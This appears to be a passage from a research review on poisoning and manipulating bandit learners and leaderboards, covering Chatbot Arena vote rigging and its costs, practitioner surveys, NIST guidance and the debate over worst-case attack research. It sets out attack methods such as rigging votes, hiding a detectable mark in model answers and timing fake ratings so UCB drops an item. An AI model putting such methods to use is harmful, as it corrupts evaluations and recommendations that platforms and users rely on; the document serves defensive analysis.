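*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes how to raise a model's ranking with only hundreds of votes. Its better strategies also use votes on comparisons that don't include the target model. These votes can work because they change other models' scores, which also affect the target's rank.

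The number of votes understates the work. The site chooses the pair, and with about 130 models the target appears in roughly one comparison in 65. To cast 3,127 useful votes, the attacker has to go through about 206,000 comparisons. The first study gives a simple formula for the cost:

$$\lceil N/m\rceil\, c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

N is the number of comparisons, m is the number allowed per account, and the last term is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the target. Without defences, only the last term matters, and it came to $440. If the site refused to count repeated prompts, each comparison would cost about $2.20 and the whole attack about $450,000. This defence would fail against a model whose answers carry a hidden mark the attacker can read.

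Betting markets suggest what such an attack might earn. Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* reports that one market on which company would top the leaderboard at the end of 2025 had a trading volume of $447,000 from 531 traders. A cheater could have won only part of that. The attack would probably lose money at $2.20 per comparison, the cost with the defence, but could be very profitable at $440 in total. Attacks cost less when the race is close. In the simulation, the second-ranked model needed 45,000 comparisons to reach first place, which would cost about $99,000 with the defence.

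LMArena's May 2025 policy lists several protections: tests for bots, a daily limit on votes from each IP address, removal of the most frequent prompts, and a delay before new rankings appear so that staff can deal with problems manually. Removing only the most frequent prompts is weaker than refusing all repeats, so the $2.20 figure doesn't describe the real site.

The site also looks for users with unusual preferences. The 2025 study on mitigations proposed a test that computes how likely a user's votes would be if the user shared the typical voter's tastes. The test catches someone who votes at random whenever the target is absent, but misses someone who copies the public ranking in those rounds. Publishing slightly falsified scores makes the copier detectable, but it also makes the leaderboard less accurate. At the threshold the researchers used, the test would also flag 1% of honest users.

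In January 2025, the site's operators said that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. They have seen a different kind of gaming. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that in 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 model tuned to please human voters, and that this version came second. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users took it for the public release, which behaved differently. Like the restaurants with free desserts, this arm improved its own rewards. The votes were genuine, so a filter for fake accounts would not have caught it.

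Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model on one LLM ranking platform, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The researchers chose which votes to remove, which outsiders can't do. Still, the result shows how little separated the top models, and an honest mistake could have had the same effect.

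LMArena chooses models by fixed weights, so it is not a bandit. A new model has a weight of 5 until it has 3,000 votes, then 1, and the ten best have a weight of 3. Votes therefore affect later exposure a little, since a model that enters the top ten appears about three times as often. If dishonest voters push a model down the ranking, UCB would almost stop showing it, but LMArena keeps it in the comparisons, where honest users can vote it back up. The simulated attacks on the leaderboard are therefore weak evidence of how a bandit would fare with the same votes.

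### Reading the silence about live bandits

The published accounts of the systems at Google, Target and MSN mention no attack on the learner. Garcelon and colleagues give hypothetical examples of advertisers and sellers with a motive to attack, and Zeng and colleagues' real-world example from 2026 is about Amazon reviews. Attacks may still have happened. Engineers write accounts of deployed systems to explain a design and report its gains, and a two-week test like Target's gives an attacker little time to discover the learner.

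Companies may also keep attacks quiet. Agarwal and colleagues remark that failures of deployed learning systems usually go unpublished, and they meant accidental failures. A company has more reason to hide a successful attack, since announcing it could invite more. LMArena is unusual because it promised to publish all the votes behind its leaderboard from July 2025. Outsiders can look for fraud in those votes, which nobody outside Google can do for thumbnails.

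Manipulation can also be hard to detect. Google judges its thumbnail system by averages over all users, and these would look the same if someone had manipulated the learners for a thousand videos out of a billion. Even a known fault can be hard to trace. Agarwal and colleagues traced one bad model at MSN to a software bug only after they could replay the learner's whole history exactly. Without such a replay, a team might never learn whether a bug or an attack caused the fault.

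Defences probably also explain some of the lack of reported attacks. A filter that removes fake accounts from a vote total can also remove them from a learner's data, even if it wasn't designed with bandits in mind. The numbers from Spotify and Reddit show that such filters catch some fakes, but not what share.

Lack of interest is the simplest explanation for the absence of reported attacks on learners that choose thumbnails and rows of products. Outsiders can't see these learners and would gain little from steering them. This explanation is much less convincing for advertising, where the arms are ads and advertisers can make money when theirs are chosen.

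Fraud may also have already poisoned bandits that nobody was targeting. People who buy fake streams or reviews want a better chart position or more stars, and needn't know how else the platform uses the data. Castle points out that artificial activity can also influence recommendations. If a bandit makes some of those recommendations, it learns from whatever fakes the filters miss.

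## Surveys of practitioners and the dispute over worst-case research

Companies rarely publicly report attacks on their systems, but their staff may describe them in an interview or an anonymous survey. Several research teams have asked people who build or protect machine-learning systems about poisoning. Many worry about it, but very few have seen it happen.

### What practitioners say

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. They asked which attack from a list would hurt the organisation most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, ahead of model theft with six. The interviewers thought the reason might be Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post offensive messages within a day of its release in 2016. One financial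 company feared a similar attack on its product recommendations, which is the closest example in the published interviews to an attack on a bandit learner.

This concern had led to little action. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems, and only six of all 28 surveyed were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said such attacks looked "futuristic" next to phishing emails and malware. The sample also leaned towards security specialists, since ten of the 28 organisations were cybersecurity companies.

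In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously. They asked about the most pressing security challenges before naming any attack, and the answers contained only seven mentions of poisoning and 35 of ordinary security problems such as access control. About 17% of the participants said that someone had got around their AI systems, but most of them gave no useful details or described something else, such as a data breach. Two described poisoning, one of them only vaguely. In the other case, employees of a partner company who feared that automation would replace them stalled or sabotaged the labelling of the training data.

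Participants who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said this was because outsiders couldn't reach their training data. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), 71.6% of 271 practitioners said that third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that the data was public. But at least 42% of those with closed data had taken some of it from public sources, where somebody could have tampered with it first.

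Grosse and colleagues also concluded from the 2023 survey that research often assumes attackers can do more than is realistic, although every attack they studied could work against some of the systems in their sample. Of 16 earlier papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of the participants took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources.

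This criticism of the quantities hardly applies to bandits. In the worked example on UCB, the attacker changed 124 rewards in a million rounds, or about 0.01%. Attackers need shares as large as those in the 13 papers only when the target is very poor. The film *Glitter*, for example, took more than 120,000 fake records.

The figure of 71.6% may also make bandits look safer than they are. When a company's learner trains on visitors' clicks, every visitor can add to the training log, and a fake visitor needs no other access to attack the learner. Yet the company could truthfully say that outsiders have no access to its training data, because visitors can't read or edit the log.

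In a more recent and much smaller survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. But these findings come from six statistical tests on 12 people's answers. After the usual correction for multiple tests, only the result for a background in privacy would remain significant.

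None of the four surveys covers bandits separately. In the 2022 survey, 6.5% of participants, or about nine people, said their organisation used reinforcement learning, the wider field that includes bandits. One of the 12 professionals in the 2026 survey had worked with reinforcement learning. Even if none of nine such people had seen an attack, the share of all such practitioners who had seen one could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

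### What stated concern can show

Practitioners' answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. Poisoning ranked first when Siva Kumar and colleagues presented a list of attacks, but few people mentioned it in reply to an open question. The 2022 survey included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some reported high concern.

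In the same survey, people who knew more about attacks on machine learning rated them as more relevant, while having experienced an attack made no significant difference. The level of concern about an attack may therefore only reflect how much people have heard or read about it.

Reports of actual attacks are better evidence, but they depend on someone noticing the fault and explaining it correctly. One participant described a malware detector that got worse because a single family of malware had flooded its training data. It looked like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter. An engineer could just as easily blame a filter for a real attack.

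These surveys are therefore better evidence of how companies prepare than of how often anyone attacks them.

### Official guidance

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Their documented cases are Tay; Gmail's spam filter, which attackers tried to retrain with millions of emails; and VirusTotal, a malware-checking service that misclassified a family of ransomware after someone submitted many slightly different samples.

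All three systems kept learning from new data after release, and Vassilev and colleagues see the cases as a warning about online learning. Their taxonomy has no heading for bandits, but a deployed bandit learner also keeps training on new feedback, often from strangers. Their general remark that poisoning is difficult therefore applies less to bandits than to most systems.

Some of their advice carries over easily to bandits, since access controls and records of where data came from can protect a bandit's log as well as any other training set. Monitoring is harder. Vassilev and colleagues explain that attacks that make a model worse overall usually show up in measures such as accuracy, which compare the model's answers with known correct ones. A bandit has no such answers for the arms it didn't pick. If an attack holds a restaurant app's booking rate at 50% from the first day, the app's records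 won't show that it could have been 60%.

Vassilev and colleagues also defend worst-case research. They consider attackers who know little about the system the most realistic, but think attacks with full knowledge are useful for testing defences. They want anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it. They also write that developers must design suitable defences before AI systems go into "critical domains". This is close to the conclusion of the argument for studying attacks on bandits, but it is limited to critical domains, which would include a clinical trial but not a restaurant app. The guidance is voluntary, and each organisation has to decide how much risk to accept.

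### Attackers who use simpler means

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that researchers assume more sophisticated attackers than companies meet. Many academic attacks depend on gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter a model's output. A security company gave the team web pages from July 2022 that its phishing detector couldn't classify with confidence. The team examined 100 pages that had evaded the detector and found simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, but no sign that the attackers had used gradients.

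Attackers also face more than one model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the outer ones, which don't necessarily use machine learning, can block most attacks. The usual measure of an attacker's effort, the number of queries to the model, also doesn't reflect the work involved. In a 2021 contest to get past phishing detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries, but it was the last of the top four to submit its solution. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning at the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021, and only three gave a cost in dollars.

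*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for software that detects network intrusions, where expensive defences against gradient attacks bring little return.

Bandit attacks don't need gradients, and the basic ones are simple. For example, an attacker can give every rival the lowest rating with almost no knowledge of the algorithm. The objection to worst-case research on bandits is therefore mainly about access, because many of the theorems assume an attacker who can rewrite other people's feedback.

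*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) proposes, as a minimum standard, that anyone who studies an attack as a security problem should give at least one convincing example of a situation that fits the attack's assumptions, preferably a real one. Fake data injection meets this standard easily, because sellers already buy reviews. Action poisoning barely meets it, because an attacker who can replace any recommendation could show users restaurant B every time. In the earlier example, teaching the learner to pick B takes 31 swaps instead of nearly a million, but the difference matters only to an attacker who needs to stay hidden or will soon lose access.

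Defenders of worst-case research reply that a guarantee against the strongest attacker also covers weaker ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues similarly that an attacker who doesn't compute gradients follows much the same procedure as one who does, but tries changes at random.

The reply is correct for theorems about defences, as long as the simple attack fits their assumptions. Successive elimination with a margin for a budget of C limits the loss however the attacker uses that budget. But a guarantee that covers an attack can still be too weak to be useful. Suppose two advertisements have click rates of 5% and 4%, and bots make up 1% of a million visits, about enough to make the worse one look better. If each bot visit changes a reward by up to 1, C is 10,000. Even without noise, the guarantee allows a loss of 3C, or 30,000 clicks, whereas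 always showing the worse advertisement would lose only 10,000.

The reply doesn't work for theorems about attacks, because a proof that a well-placed attacker needs only 124 changes doesn't show what an ordinary fraudster can achieve.

A realistic description of the attacker can also lead to a better defence. Suppose each fake visitor takes up a round and clicks only if the page shows the target. The attacker can fix this rule before the learner chooses, so the attack fits the weaker corruption model. The platform can then use BARBAR, whose regret bound for an unknown budget is far lower than that of the algorithm for an attacker who sees each pick. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly argue that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common.

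So the realism objection is a good reason not to assume the strongest attacker by default, but it is not an argument against working out the worst a fake visitor could do.

### Whether publication helps attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. They argue that the answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside science would make the same discovery anyway. Publishing flaws in ordinary software often favours defenders, but they warn AI researchers not to assume the same of AI research.

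The usual reply is that security shouldn't depend on secrecy. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. UCB has no key, because anyone who knows the rule and the data can work out the next pick. The principle is therefore more a reason to change UCB than to publish it. A learner that chooses at random, such as BARBAR, has something like a key in its random draws, which the attacker can't know in advance, so the principle supports publishing BARBAR's whole design.

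Attackers would probably have discovered the basic method without any papers, since it resembles the click fraud that prompted Lykouris and colleagues to design their defence. The theorems add less obvious details, such as how much more influence a fake rating can have when an item has few genuine ones. Those details could help an attacker, but a platform can also use them to decide which ratings to check first.

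Whether a defence exists depends on the attack. A platform can check bookings at the source but often can't check clicks, and a more robust learner performs somewhat worse when there is no attack. A software company can send its customers a patch that removes a flaw, but a platform that learns of a bandit attack must first decide how large an attack to prepare for.

Getting the defence into use may be the bigger problem. Only five of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Many security analysts assumed that popular software libraries were already secure, and some organisations expected their cloud provider to handle security. A robust algorithm is unlikely to reach these organisations unless someone builds it into the software they already use.

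This objection is strongest against publishing a working attack on a specific live service before its operator has had time to respond. It is much weaker against general theorems, which leave out a platform's fraud filters and current data. It applies only to publishing the research, not to doing it, since a company can use unpublished results.

### Whether the effort belongs elsewhere

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that supposedly happened in the real world and argues that other measures could often have reduced the risk at less cost. Some of the attacks wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wants. Academics carried out others, and it was unclear who else would want to. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that attackers have methods other than deceiving the model.

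For a bandit, the obvious alternatives are access control, account verification and monitoring, which deal with different people. Access control keeps intruders out of the log but doesn't stop fake visitors, who use the site like everyone else. Account verification stops some fake visitors but not authorised staff, such as the labellers in the 2022 survey who sabotaged training data. Staff who record outcomes in a clinical trial have similar access.

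Supporters of the theory can reply that it shows how much checking is enough, which is true if the platform supplies some numbers. In the example with two advertisements, fake visitors who click only on the worse one put it ahead once they make up about 1% of visits. If 5% of all visits are fake, a filter has to catch at least 81% of the fakes to prevent this. For the restaurants with booking rates of 60% and 50%, fake visits would have to reach 9% to put the worse one ahead, so at 5% the better one stays ahead without a filter.

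That calculation only compares averages and assumes fake visits arrive at a steady rate. Worst-case analysis covers an attacker who chooses when to send them. Suppose users can rate any restaurant 0 or 1, the app runs UCB, and the better restaurant has 100 genuine ratings averaging 0.6. If about 215 fake ratings of 0 arrive at that point, and no more follow, UCB won't recommend the restaurant again in a million rounds. With 5% of visits fake, the platform would get about 50,000 fake visits over that time. The attacker needs fewer than one in 200 of them, but a platform that relied on the first calculation would conclude it was safe.

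The theory therefore helps a platform decide when to check as well as how much. But neither calculation can establish that 5% of the platform's visits are fake, or what share of those its filter catches, so the platform has to measure both. This makes the objection about priorities a strong argument against a research programme that produces only theorems, though it gives little reason to do without theorems altogether.

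A small platform with no account checks should probably add some before it switches to a robust algorithm, because the algorithm's guarantee is useful only while the number of fake accounts stays within some limit.
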